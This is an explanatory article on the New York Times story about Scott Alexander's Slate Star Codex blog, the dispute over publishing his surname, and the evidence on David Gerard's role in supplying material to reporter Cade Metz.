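# David Gerard, Scott Alexander and the New York Times Story on Slate Star Codex

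## What happened to Slate Star Codex in 2020 and 2021?

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog about science, medicine, philosophy and politics that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in February 2013. It became a gathering place for the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who study how to reason well and often worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In June 2020 Alexander took the blog down because Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, planned to print his full name. The Times published its article in February 2021, after Alexander had published the name himself. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and long-standing critic of the rationalists, said he had supplied Metz with material while he was the most active editor of Wikipedia's article on the blog.

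Scott Alexander blogged under his real first and middle names, without his surname. Before SSC he wrote for LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk, founded in 2009. By 2020 SSC had 1,557 posts, and Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that it drew roughly 20,000 visits a day and 100 to 1,000 comments per post. He never worked in the tech industry, but many people in it read him. He described himself as a Democrat, but he also wrote on subjects where many Democrats would have disagreed with him, such as why so few programmers are women. He published a long rebuttal of neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement of the online right around the writer Curtis Yarvin.

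Gerard has been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. He is also a leading editor of RationalWiki, a wiki that mocks and rebuts what its editors consider pseudoscience or extremism, and he has written books against cryptocurrency. Like Alexander, he once wrote on LessWrong. He later took part in SneerClub, an online group for mocking the rationalists.

Some people around the blog already knew Metz. The day after the takedown, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend of the rationalists though not quite one of them, wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had known and trusted Metz as a reporter on quantum computing.

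### The takedown

According to *Still Alive*, Alexander's post of January 2021, an SSC reader told a Times reporter that the blog would make a good subject, and the reporter followed it up. Metz was asking for interviews by June 2020. He told Aaronson that the rationalists' early warnings about the coronavirus had helped draw him to the subject. In the post that replaced the blog, Alexander (2020) recalled that Metz had told him much the same and promised a "mostly positive piece" about an interesting meeting place for people in tech.

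Alexander began the interview by asking whether the article would give his real name, and they never got to the interview questions. Metz said he would talk to his editor, and later told Alexander that the paper could not publish the piece without the name. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that Metz had apologized and that he believed the apology. Late on Monday 22 June, he deleted the whole blog and replaced it with one post, accusing the Times in the headline of threatening his safety.

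His reasons were partly professional. Psychiatrists try to keep their personal lives out of their work with patients, and a patient who read his blog would learn too much about him. He also said that he had received death threats and that some of his readers had been "swatted", meaning that a hoaxer's false emergency call had sent armed police to their homes. And he feared for his job. *Still Alive* traces that fear to the early 2010s, when he blogged under his full name. An interviewer for a post he badly wanted found the blog and asked whether it made him unprofessional, and he then failed to get any training place that year. He deleted that blog and started again without his surname.

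Alexander later qualified these reasons. In January he wrote that the death threats were ordinary by the standards of the internet, and that anonymity "probably wasn't literally necessary to keep me alive" but let him feel safe and comfortable. He had not guarded his legal name well either. He had published academic papers under it in ways that a clever reader could trace, and Gerard would argue that it had never been secret. Alexander wanted only to prevent a patient or an employer from searching for his legal name and finding the blog at once. A Times article would have made that connection permanent, although a determined reader could already get from the blog to his name easily.

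The farewell post drew 513,000 readers. Alexander asked them to write politely to the paper's technology editor, who received between several hundred and several thousand emails at work. He later apologized, saying he had imagined that Times editors had staff to sort their mail. He also regretted giving the paper barely a day's notice before he deleted the blog, which he thought must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum.

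At Alexander's request, supporters wrote a one-sentence petition urging the Times to leave his real name out of the piece. More than six thousand people signed it in the first few days, including the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt and the philosopher Peter Singer. Alexander later put the total at 7,500; Aaronson remembered 8,000.

### The argument over the name

The Times would not discuss an unpublished story. Its spokeswoman said only that when the paper reports on newsworthy or influential figures, it aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can. The paper's rules did not clearly cover a case like Alexander's. Jackson (2020) explained in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, an article for the New Statesman, that the paper permits anonymous sources only as a last resort and since 2016 has required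 senior editors to approve them. But those rules chiefly concern people who comment on something other than themselves, and Alexander was the subject of the story. Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, said in remarks quoted by The Desk (2020) that no guidelines cover every privacy situation, and that editors weigh fairness and privacy against their main goal of telling readers what they know.

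That sounds like a matter of judgment, and critics pointed out that Metz had reportedly invoked a fixed policy. In the National Review article *What an NYT reporter's doxing threat says about the paper's 'standards'*, Hoonhout (2020) argued that the absence of a firm rule cast doubt on Metz's claim that he could not secure anonymity. Hoonhout's main example was a Times profile of the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House from earlier that year, which referred to one of the hosts as "Virgil Texas". The Washington Free Beacon added the examples of a pseudonymous baseball analyst, an Apple executive, and an SSC commenter called "bean", who said Metz had readily agreed to use his pseudonym in the SSC story.

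The podcast is the closest parallel, since its host was a subject and not just a source, but it is not exact. The Times had told its readers that Texas lived and worked under that name, whereas Alexander practised medicine under his legal name. The paper might have cited this difference in its defence, but it did not answer the Free Beacon's questions about why it treated Alexander differently. Times staff seem to have been unsure too. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* described employees disagreeing over the decision, and Alexander said that four Times journalists had sent him sympathetic messages that gave incompatible accounts of the rules.

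Jackson's view was more guarded than that of most people who wrote about the affair that week. He saw no obvious reason to print Alexander's name, and he noted that the paper's procedures might simply have overridden Alexander's interests. He also found the name himself in about half an hour. He warned that nearly everything the public knew came from Alexander, whose defenders trusted him because they had read him for years, while outsiders had only "his word to go on". The name might turn out to be integral to a story nobody had yet seen. In July a source told The Verge that "not a word" of that story had been written on the day the blog came down. If so, the people predicting a hatchet job and those predicting a friendly feature were all guessing about an unwritten article.

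Many of Alexander's supporters called the plan doxxing, meaning publishing identifying details that a person has tried to keep private. The plan was legal. *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, a post on Reason's law blog, the Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that no general law forbids doxxing and that the word has no clear definition beyond narrow cases such as publishing bank account numbers.

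Metz explained his reasoning more fully nearly four years later, in an interview with a member of the rationalist community, who published it as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024). Metz said that Alexander was influential and that the blog's takedown made this clearer. He said that once a person is worth writing about, a newspaper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. He considered the ethics of psychiatry to be Alexander's concern and not the paper's. He also said he had found Alexander's full name in less than five minutes.

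Metz and Alexander disagree about who has to justify their position. Metz would print the name unless the subject can justify an exception, while Alexander thinks the subject has a right to stay anonymous unless the newspaper can show a public interest in the name. He thought influence alone did not create that interest, since most influential bloggers never set out to become influential. The name was easy to find, but this supports Metz's case less than he suggests. Printing it would have revealed little to a curious reader of the blog, but Alexander was worried about patients who had never heard of the blog.

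### Back under his own name

In July 2020 Alexander put the old posts back online with the comments closed. That month The New Yorker ran a long article about the affair that did not give his surname. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on SSC, thought the article was reasonably fair and critical mostly of the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley. He wrote in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* that he hoped the Times might now drop its own piece as stale.

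The Times did not, or at least it never told Alexander so. In September he reported that he had heard nothing from the paper, although someone there had asked an acquaintance of his for an interview in August. Meanwhile the protest had backfired, because it showed hostile strangers that he cared about his name, and they were posting it all over Twitter. He concluded that he could not stay anonymous, agreed with his employer to leave gradually, and began talks with the newsletter company Substack.

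On 21 January 2021 he opened a successor blog there, Astral Codex Ten, and signed its first post, *Still Alive*, with his full name, Scott Siskind. He said he believed the Times had decided not to publish its article and that he had only minor complaints left about the paper. The Times published the article on 13 February.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

Metz's article presented SSC as the epicenter of the Rationalists and a place that upheld the right to discuss contentious things. In the article, Friedman praised it as the one site he knew where people with very different views could talk civilly. In the next paragraph, Metz wrote that "the voices also included white supremacists and neo-fascists." According to the article, only those Friedman called "social justice warriors" struggled to be heard.

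Metz argued that the blog mattered because of its readership. He called SSC "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and wrote that the decisions of tech companies and their leaders end up affecting millions. He cited praise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and traced links between the rationalists, the investor Peter Thiel and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

Several of the claims concerned Alexander's own writing. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who proposed a link between race and IQ, and that in another post he had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people". Metz also wrote that Alexander had included the neoreactionary philosopher Nick Land's blog in his list of links, described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry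 Potter books, and said that affirmative action was hard to tell apart from discrimination against white men. According to Metz, a reader had noticed similarities between Alexander's posts on women in technology and the memo for which Google fired the engineer James Damore.

According to Metz, he and his editor woke to a torrent of abuse the morning after the takedown, and readers of the blog shared Metz's address and phone number on Twitter.

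### The reply and the reception

Alexander answered four of these claims within about a day, in *Statement on New York Times Article*. His strongest answer concerned the claim that he had "aligned himself" with Murray in a post. That post was about poverty. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver from Kentucky could retrain as a programmer, and both favored a basic income instead. The Times set that agreement beside a separate remark about Murray's views on race, which Alexander called offensive, and left readers to connect the two.

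Each of the two sentences is true, but together they suggest something that neither post supports. Alexander slightly overstates his case when he calls the position he shared with Murray "unrelated", since the passage he quoted in his defense does discuss heredity and class, though only to say that neither man would attribute all class differences to heredity. It does not discuss race. When ZMD raised this with Metz in 2024, Metz answered that what he had written was true, that people could interpret it in different ways, and that Alexander and his circle often discussed such subjects. He also said that he had done a great deal of reporting for the story, not all of it published. Readers of the article could not assess the unpublished reporting.

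Alexander did make the Voldemort comparison. He said he had aimed it in 2014 at a particular group of feminists whom he accused of bullying vulnerable people, and that by 2017 he had crossed the line out and added a plea to stop quoting it out of context. "Some feminists" is a fair description of that target, but the article omitted the bullying accusation and the fact that he had crossed the line out.

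Alexander stood by his view that the gender imbalance in technology comes mainly from differences in interest that show up by high school, rather than from discrimination by employers. He denied that this made him a bad ally, and quoted his earlier statement that his research suggested no average difference in ability. He said he had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party. He had never met the other right-wing figures in the article, though he had corresponded with one of them after writing a 30,000-word condemnation of the man's ideas.

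Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz and urging others to talk to him, and was dismayed by the result. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) listed fourteen objections. He complained that the article insinuated things through word choice and omission, though he did not accuse it of making false statements. Metz wrote that when he approached Alexander to discuss the blog "it vanished", which Aaronson thought made a psychiatrist who had explained himself to the whole world sound like a fugitive. He added that Land had been on the list of links at a time when people knew him mainly for strange writing about AI, and that the article left out the blog's early warnings about the virus, the success that had first interested Metz.

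Aaronson may have been too generous about the accuracy of the Times article. In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Robby Soave pointed to a sentence in the Times article saying that Damore's memo attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". The memo said that such differences "may in part explain" the shortage. The error mattered because the Times article used the memo to characterize Alexander's posts.

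The article also had defenders, some of whom had known the rationalist scene for years. They asked readers to consider Metz's point of view. He had set out to write an ordinary feature under what he understood to be his paper's rules. His subject then deleted a large website to keep his surname out of the article, and many people attacked the reporter. Anyone in Metz's position would wonder what Alexander was afraid of, and the posts on Murray, feminism and neoreaction seem a plausible answer, since a psychiatrist might not want patients to read them. This argument explains why Metz chose that material, but it is a weaker defense of how he handled it. It also ignores Alexander's account of losing a job over a blog that had nothing controversial on it.

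Some later evidence favored Metz's suspicions. Screenshots circulated that February of a 2014 email in which Alexander appeared to tell an acquaintance that he found much of value in neoreactionary writing. The journalist Eric Newcomer, who had defended the Times piece on Clubhouse, wrote about the email in *Weekend reading*. Topher Brennan, who had posted the screenshots, told Newcomer they were "100% real". Alexander declined to discuss them. If genuine, the email suggests that he did not engage with neoreaction only to refute it. It does not show that he belonged to the movement, and it has no bearing on the Murray passage.

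Boing Boing (2021) took a middle position. It called the thesis that tech titans are in with the far right serious, but said the article was a mess that based it on a tenuous story about one blog. The claim that SSC was a gateway to extremism could at least be tested. Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the rationalists, recalled telling Metz to look at the blog's annual reader survey or at traffic to right-wing sites. The Times article described this as a demand that he prove statistically which side was right. Metz told ZMD that he had checked everything with her before publication and that she had objected only afterwards.

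Alexander's last charge was that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his public protest. He suspected that Metz had written the piece under pressure, and he asked readers not to cause the reporter any trouble. His evidence was thin. It came from unnamed people "in the know" who had warned him, and it was hard to reconcile with his January post, three weeks earlier, which dismissed the theory of a planned attack. In that post, however, he had noticed a real change in the paper's interviews, from mostly people who liked him before the takedown to people who did not in the week after it. He offered two innocent explanations: reporters who see a man delete his website may wonder what he is hiding, and reporters often leave the hostile interviews until last.

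## What has David Gerard said about Scott Alexander, his blog and his name?

Gerard had openly criticized Alexander for about six years when the Times took an interest in the blog. Before he became a critic, the two men were regulars on the same forum, and Gerard sometimes recommended Alexander's posts. The fullest account of the change is *Reliable Sources* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains, who admires Alexander, admits to strong opinions about Gerard and portrays him as the rationalists' vindictive ex. Its quotations from Gerard's old comments are more reliable than its theory of his motives. Gerard declined to comment for it, saying that the writer could surely "cobble together something from the extant public records."

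### From LessWrong regular to opponent

Gerard began posting on LessWrong in October 2010, after a friend urged him to. He had already started a RationalWiki article about the forum, in which he called Yudkowsky very smart and complained of a personality cult around him. Over the next few years he wrote more than three thousand comments, most of them earnest and civil. He said he was there for the really smart people. He agreed with Alexander that one of the forum's faults was the flood of posts that made no sense to newcomers unless they already shared its beliefs about superhuman AI.

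From early on, Gerard disliked the forum's jargon and thought its maxim that politics is "the mindkiller" protected a libertarian outlook from challenge. A few posters occasionally raised race and IQ, which repelled him, and after someone brought the subject up at a meetup, he decided not to attend another. He also became preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the forum in which a future superintelligence blackmails people who failed to help create it.

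In the summer of 2013, Gerard commiserated with another user about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site. By early 2014 he found quite a lot of the site "utterly offputting and repellent" and was working steadily on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction. That summer he argued with Yudkowsky, who accused him of a pattern of malicious lying and asked people not to take Gerard's word for things.

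TracingWoodgrains attributes much of this to a dispute on Wikipedia. In August 2013 Gerard locked the article on Chelsea Manning, the army leaker, during a fight over its title. Wikipedia's arbitration committee admonished him for it and banned a close friend of his, and he came away bitter. But he had made the remark about racists and sexists a couple of weeks before that fight began, and his distaste for the talk about race and IQ was already familiar. The Wikipedia dispute probably did not start the quarrel, though it may have soured him further.

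Gerard and Alexander argued directly in 2014. In TracingWoodgrains' summary, Gerard thought Alexander was far too charitable and calm about neoreactionaries, even when he rebutted them, and not nice enough to the social justice left. Alexander thought Gerard was an obsessive who kept smearing him on distorted or invented grounds. He complained that Gerard demanded charity without giving any, and that Gerard would not stop until Alexander refused to talk to anyone who disagreed with him.

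Alexander had already answered the first complaint at length in "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a rebuttal of neoreaction that he published on 20 October 2013. In much of it he argues with Michael Anissimov, a former employee of Yudkowsky's AI institute who had become a neoreactionary and held that society was getting worse. Anissimov pointed to a steep rise in recorded crime. Alexander replied that the homicide rate had stayed fairly steady, so people were probably reporting more crime, not committing more. In their article *Scott Alexander*, as it stood in March 2021, RationalWiki's editors described the FAQ as "what is generally regarded as the definitive takedown of neoreaction", but noted that he later took back some of its points.

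A rebuttal does not fully answer Gerard's complaint, though, because he objected to the tone of Alexander's writing and the company Alexander kept. RationalWiki's editors made the same point with examples: Alexander's list of recommended blogs was full of neoreactionaries, his commenters discussed them at length, and he mentioned Yarvin's blog expecting his readers to recognize it at once.

Alexander regarded this openness as a virtue. In the FAQ he had written of "the sane 30%-or-so of feminists", and when readers asked what he meant, he said that a sane person was willing to argue rationally with someone they were tempted to consider an evil enemy. He had neoreactionaries in mind. Gerard was therefore faulting him for something he did on principle, and more evidence about Alexander's opinions could not have settled that disagreement. Alexander's record on the social justice left is more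 mixed than Gerard allowed, since he had also defended trigger warnings and written that discrimination still existed and had massive economic costs.

It is also unclear how many neoreactionaries there were. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard himself once cited a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's members identified as neoreactionary. The survey covered the forum, not Alexander's blog, but many people read both.

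### The post about pseudonyms

Gerard gave his view of the naming dispute on 3 July 2020, eleven days after the blog came down, in response to an editorial in CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. In *Why CoinDesk Respects Pseudonymity*, executive editor Marc Hochstein had blamed the loss of the blog on "an outdated media practice" and promised that CoinDesk would not expose people who used pseudonyms.

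In *CoinDesk's new scammer identity protection rule*, Gerard (2020) was mostly concerned with fraud. He argued that investors need to know who is promoting a scheme because scammers tend to be repeat offenders. Hochstein had made an exception for proven scammers, but Gerard thought the money would be gone by the time anyone had proof.

Gerard warned readers that he and Alexander were slightly acquainted and thought poorly of one another, and he advised taking the post "with a dash of salt". He said he would leave out the surname because the post was not really about Alexander.

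Gerard gave three reasons for saying the name was no secret. Alexander had used his surname freely in public for years. He had put it on a blog post that was republished in an academic book from Springer about the technological singularity. And two days earlier, he had admitted failing to keep his identity secret in Benjamin Powers's CoinDesk article *I Failed Terribly at Keeping My Identity Secret* (2020). Gerard commented that this was because he "barely tried". He concluded that the surname was "not in any way a secret, and never has been", and that it was false to call its publication doxxing. He added that Hochstein had known the name was public and had used the word in a headline anyway.

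Gerard's first two premises are sound. Alexander has said that he blogged under his full name in the early 2010s and lost a job over it, which supports the first premise. The simpler account in his February 2021 statement, that he started a blog in college and left off his last name to stay anonymous, supports it less.

"Barely tried" is harder to defend. When Aaronson discovered the blog in early 2015, his one reservation was Alexander's "strange insistence on maintaining pseudonymity". Alexander may have been careless, but a reader could see he was trying five years before the Times contacted him. His statement that he failed to keep his name secret also implies that he wanted to.

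The bigger problem is Gerard's step from "not secret" to "not doxxing". Alexander had argued in 2017 that taking a name people can find and spreading it widely is itself doxxing. On that view, what matters is how many people learn the name who would never have looked for it. The word has no settled definition, so its meaning can't decide the dispute. But Gerard himself conceded most of the point a few paragraphs later, when he listed what he called strong arguments against printing the surname: Alexander was a psychiatrist and the publicity would "absolutely affect his work", he was famous under the pen name, and an obscure academic book is a very different place from The New York Times. If the two places are so different, an editor can learn very little from the Springer reprint about whether to print the name.

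Gerard's own post followed the distinction by withholding the surname but linking to the book that contained it, roughly the arrangement Alexander wanted to keep. Meanwhile, Gerard was pressing on Wikipedia for the article about the blog to cite the same reprint.

### The case for printing it

Gerard argued that Slate Star Codex was news because powerful people read it, both at the top of Silicon Valley and in the British prime minister's office. He described Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, as a huge fan who was "highly influenced by Alexander's ideas on IQ and genetics". He cited the questions that the British politician Tony Benn wanted people to ask of the powerful, including where they got their power and to whom they answer. Gerard thought it was fair to know who has such power, especially when the blog was the subject of the story and not merely a source for it.

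This is a better argument than the one about secrecy, because it gives a reason to print the name even if printing it does harm. But it doesn't explain why readers needed Alexander's surname, since his influence came from essays that anyone could read and criticize under the name on them. Gerard's comparison with crypto promoters works because a surname can help a reporter look for hidden employers, money or conflicts of interest, but he did not suggest that Alexander was hiding any of these. Gerard also complained that Powers had avoided saying which of Alexander's ideas he was asking about, but Gerard did not describe them either, beyond the words "IQ and genetics".

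The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* separated half a dozen questions that people in the quarrel had conflated, and argued that it was up to Alexander when to merge his two identities. Gerard would have left the decision to editors. He asked an experienced journalist at a British newspaper how the financial press handles names, and concluded that "it always depends", which makes naming a matter of judgment, much as the Times's standards editor had described it. Gerard never claimed that editors could reach only one decision.

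Gerard was less patient with Alexander's readers. He wrote that they had blown the affair up into "something absolutely huge" and kept repeating a false claim about doxxing. As far as he knew, Metz was the only person whose personal details had been exposed. Alexander later apologized for the flood of email his readers had sent, but he had no reason to concede that they were spreading a falsehood, since he thought the claim was true. Gerard's remark about Metz became outdated when strangers began posting Alexander's surname on Twitter.

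### After the Times article

A month after the Times published its story, Gerard discussed Alexander on the podcast I Don't Speak German (2021), whose 14 March episode was about Alexander and his blog. The other guest was Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a critical book on neoreaction. In *I Don't Speak German #85*, a later post on his own site about another appearance on the show, Gerard called Alexander "a massive and explicit fan of eugenics". He said Alexander was also a fan of "human biodiversity", which Gerard glossed as scientific racism, of sterilizing people Alexander considered unfit, and of the neoreactionary movement. For evidence, he told readers to listen to the podcast.

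A reader objected underneath that Alexander had written 30,000 words against neoreaction. The objection is a good one. In 2014 Gerard had complained that Alexander rebutted the neoreactionaries too gently, and now he was calling Alexander their explicit fan. RationalWiki's editors wrote in their article that Alexander "is critical of neoreactionaries". They write collectively, so their words are not Gerard's, but he was a leading editor of the site, and its account of Alexander is more careful than his own.

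There is a similar gap on eugenics. The article *Scott Alexander* says that he advocates "a positive version" of it. That usually means encouraging people with desirable traits to have children, which is very different from sterilizing people deemed unfit. Gerard had once held a similar view. TracingWoodgrains quotes him encouraging people on LessWrong to donate sperm, partly to "add a human of higher intelligence to the population".

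Gerard's charge about race and IQ is better supported. People who believe in genetic differences between races, especially in intelligence, call their ideas "human biodiversity", or HBD. RationalWiki's editors cited a May 2017 post in which Alexander identified with the "hereditarian left". They cited another from the same month in which he supported the hypothesis that some inherited diseases are common among Ashkenazi Jews because of past selection for intelligence. They objected that the evidence favors chance inheritance in a population descended from few ancestors. They also complained that people with far more extreme views on race commented on his blog. But they noted that he banned discussion of race and gender from the blog's open threads. They also noted that, under pressure from friends, he later moved "culture war" arguments from the blog's Reddit forum to a new one, which he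 disclaimed but continued to recommend.

Alexander's reply to the Times about Charles Murray does not reach these other posts.

It also does not cover the private email that Topher Brennan released. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by the GitHub user segyges, reproduces the text with a hostile commentary. The email is dated 20 February 2014, four months after the FAQ, and lists things that Alexander thought neoreactionaries had got right. The list begins with the statement that HBD "is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct", with a link to a long article on the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans. Alexander asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said so.

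Segyges insists that the only possible reading is that Alexander thought Black Americans were probably less intelligent for genetic reasons. The link supports that reading, but Alexander's sentence is more hedged than Segyges's paraphrase. The commentary makes a stronger point about crime. In the email, Alexander credited "Michael", most likely Anissimov, with alerting him to a tenfold rise in crime over a century, and called it really important. He had already explained away most of that rise in the FAQ.

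The philosopher David Thorstad has since written a critical survey of Alexander's dealings with HBD on both of his blogs. In the LessWrong discussion *Human biodiversity part 4 astral codex ten*, one reader objected that Thorstad had treated the email as an endorsement of all of neoreaction, although Alexander says in it that neoreactionaries produce endless garbage with a few tiny nuggets of gold. That is a fair defense of Alexander on neoreaction, but a weaker one on race, because HBD was the first nugget he chose. Alexander declined to discuss the email. If it is genuine, it supports Gerard's suspicion about what Alexander believed in 2014, but it fits badly with the word "explicit", because Alexander was asking a correspondent to keep it quiet.

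## Did Gerard shape the New York Times article?

Two days after the Times published its article, Aaronson (2021) took back his promise to keep talking to Metz. In *On standing up sans backbone* he listed what he would first need to understand: what the editors had done, how the rationalists' early warnings about the coronavirus had been left out, and how "an angry SneerClubber, David Gerard", had ended up, by his own boast, "basically dictating" the content. Aaronson had no inside knowledge. In his first post on the article he had written that he didn't know which choices were Metz's and which were the editors'.

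TracingWoodgrains made the fuller accusation in 2024. In this account, Alexander's June 2020 announcement gave Gerard a long-awaited chance to provide the New York Times with ten years of notes on everything he hated about Alexander, and to help get Alexander's surname into print.

TracingWoodgrains presents this as part of Gerard's habit of feeding material to writers, whose published work Wikipedia can then cite. The main precedent is Sandifer's book on neoreaction. In May 2016 Gerard said he had spent six months researching, editing and helping to publicize it. Someone in their circle reviewed the book, and Gerard cited the review in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains also says that, years later, Gerard boasted of providing background for a harshly critical Guardian article about a conference.

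The habit makes the accusation plausible, but Sandifer's book is weak evidence that Gerard shaped the Times article. Sandifer was a close friend of his who published the book herself and thanked him in it. Metz had editors and fact-checkers, and he and Gerard had a history.

### Gerard's account of his part

The main evidence is what Gerard wrote after the article came out. TracingWoodgrains is the source for the quotes, though Aaronson's question shows that people were discussing such a boast by 15 February. Gerard wrote that he had "sent Metz SO MUCH material" and could see "the ghosts of what i sent" in the text. He added that multiple sources backed every phrase, but that the Times had run it all through its "mealymouthed centrist filter". On a page for mocking the rationalists, he wrote that the published version "isn't the article we wanted" but was good enough, and that he suspected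 Metz had wanted it stronger too. TracingWoodgrains also reports, only in paraphrase, that Gerard said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name.

Gerard was writing partly for people who would admire him for it, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But his claim gets some support from a Wikipedia editor who described him as a source for the Times in August 2020. That was six months before publication, so the editor can't have been relying on the later boast. Gerard very probably did send Metz material, and perhaps a great deal of it.

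The same remarks fit badly with the word "dictating". Gerard claimed to see traces of his material, but complained about what the paper had done to the rest. He wrote that he suspected Metz had wanted a stronger article, which suggests that he knew little or nothing about the discussions between Metz and the editors. If multiple sources did back every phrase, as Gerard said, Metz had more to go on than Gerard's word.

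### Metz and Gerard before 2020

Metz had written about Gerard long before he wrote about Alexander. According to TracingWoodgrains, Metz spent years muckraking about Wikipedia, and his coverage included a 2009 dispute that cost Gerard some of his privileges there. The Register's *Wikisupremes eject UK Wikispokesman from inner circle* (2009) is an example of the coverage.

Gerard was then Wikipedia's volunteer press contact in Britain. He was also one of the few people who could see the internet addresses behind user accounts and permanently erase data from the site. Wikipedia's arbitration committee, the elected panel that settles its disputes, took both powers away. It accused him of spreading private data about a user and of "failing to maintain proper decorum in public fora." Mike Godwin, general counsel of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, objected that the committee had not made its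 case and might have defamed Gerard. The committee erased its decision, and Gerard resigned the powers. The Register treated the story as farce, pointed readers to a photograph of Gerard in goth makeup, and noted that he had not answered its questions.

Gerard therefore had little reason to see Metz as an ally, and at first he doesn't seem to have. On 24 June 2020, two days after the blog came down, he called Metz a fan who had written "a puff piece". According to The Verge's source, nobody had written a word of the article by the day of the takedown. Someone in regular contact with Metz would probably have known that, and would hardly have taken him for a fan.

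This is the best clue to when the two men were in touch. If Gerard was being candid on 24 June, he probably began sending material after that date, and according to the Wikipedia editor's description, he was among the sources by August. Alexander's impression was that the paper turned to people who disliked him in the week after the takedown, which fits this timing. But the date of first contact is unknown, and so is who approached whom. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard's opportunity came after Alexander's announcement, but does not date any message.

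### The decision to print the name

The order of events matters most for the decision to print Alexander's surname. Alexander says Metz told him before the takedown that the paper required it, and Gerard was still calling Metz a fan two days after the takedown. Unless the two were already in contact, which nothing indicates, the paper planned to print the name before Gerard encouraged it.

Gerard might still have helped persuade the paper to keep to its plan. Metz told ZMD in March 2024 that the paper had "countless discussions" about the name, and the article did not appear for nearly eight months, so an outsider had time to influence the decision. Metz's reasons also resemble those Gerard gave in public in July 2020. Both men thought that Alexander was influential enough to write about and that his name was no secret. In the interview, Metz also cited a more recent sign of that influence,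 a mention of Slate Star Codex in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

But a technology reporter could have thought of these reasons without Gerard, and Metz had found the name himself within minutes. He said the Times would cease to serve its purpose if it left out obvious things. He spoke throughout of "our view" and of what "we decided", which suggests that the decision was made with editors, though it doesn't identify them. By the time the article appeared in February 2021, there was little left to decide, because Alexander had signed his new blog with his full name three weeks earlier.

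ZMD did not ask about Gerard, and Metz did not mention him in the published conversation, which ZMD edited heavily for clarity. Metz therefore neither confirmed nor denied Gerard's account there. He did say that his job was to give everyone's point of view a place in the story, including the views of people "who don't agree with Scott Alexander". Gerard was plainly one of those people, so by Metz's standard there was nothing irregular about hearing from him or letting what he said affect the article.

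### Where the claims could have come from

TracingWoodgrains does not reproduce any of the material Gerard sent or match it to any passage in the Times article. Without the messages, readers can only consider who could have supplied individual claims.

The claim most likely to have come from Gerard is that Alexander had included Nick Land's blog in his list of links. According to Aaronson, the link dated from before Land turned to neoreaction, so a reporter new to the subject in 2020 would have needed an old copy of the page or help from someone who had watched Alexander's blog for years. Gerard had done so, and he had repeatedly revised RationalWiki's article on neoreaction since 2014. RationalWiki's editors also criticized the list, but the version of their article that does so dates from a month after the Times story, so it does not prove that Metz took the point from them. Other long-time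 readers also knew about the list, and anyone could have looked up the old page in a web archive.

The Voldemort comparison is harder to trace to any one person. Alexander had asked people to stop quoting it out of context, so critics must already have been passing it around. Gerard or any of the others could have sent it to Metz. Metz could also have found it on the blog, which was back online from July 2020. The article left out the crossing-out. Metz may have first seen the line in someone's collection of damaging quotations, or he may equally have read the post and thought the revision unimportant.

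Both posts behind the passage on Charles Murray were public, and anyone could have found them by searching the blog for his name. Race and IQ was one of Gerard's subjects, so he would have had good reason to point Metz to them. But the passage is unfair in how it sets the two posts side by side, which was a writing choice, and Metz accepted responsibility for it. He told ZMD that such subjects came up often in the community and with Alexander, "whether it's in print or not in print", and that there was a "dancing around those areas". He said that giving an accurate view of this was very difficult, but that he had tried really hard and felt he had succeeded.

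The words "not in print" suggest that Metz was relying partly on what people had told him. Gerard may have been one of them, but he wasn't the only critic available. The article quoted Sandifer as a scholar who follows the rationalists. She and Gerard had worked on the same material for years, so if she gave Metz a point that Gerard also made, no outsider could tell which of them was his source. Gerard's phrase "we wanted" suggests that he saw himself as one of several critics with similar hopes for the article.

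TracingWoodgrains had similar trouble establishing whether Gerard had influenced earlier journalism. Breitbart and the German newspaper FAZ had linked neoreaction to LessWrong, and TracingWoodgrains suspected that both took the idea from articles Gerard had shaped. FAZ replied that the notes for its article no longer existed and that it could not reconstruct how the piece was written. The suspicion may be right, but a journalist could notice the overlap without reading anything by Gerard. TechCrunch had also reported that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong, a remark TracingWoodgrains calls reasonable and accurate.

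Some of the article came from sources other than Gerard. Friedman supplied the praise for the blog's civil discussions, Kelsey Piper spoke to Metz by phone, and Metz knew firsthand about the abuse he had received.

### What Metz did with other people's help

Aaronson's own experience is useful evidence against his accusation. He spent many hours helping Metz, answering calls and emails and giving context for Metz's other interviews. He also suggested people in the rationalist community, then spent as much time again urging them to talk. Some agreed, some refused, and a few were livid that he had passed on their email addresses.

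When the article came out, Aaronson had fourteen complaints about it. For each one, he asked himself whether he should have told Metz something that would have prevented it, and he concluded that he had. For example, he had explained that rationalism could lead people away from extremism as well as toward it, and that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump. Metz used none of this. Aaronson had sent him a great deal of material, but that was not enough to determine what Metz wrote.

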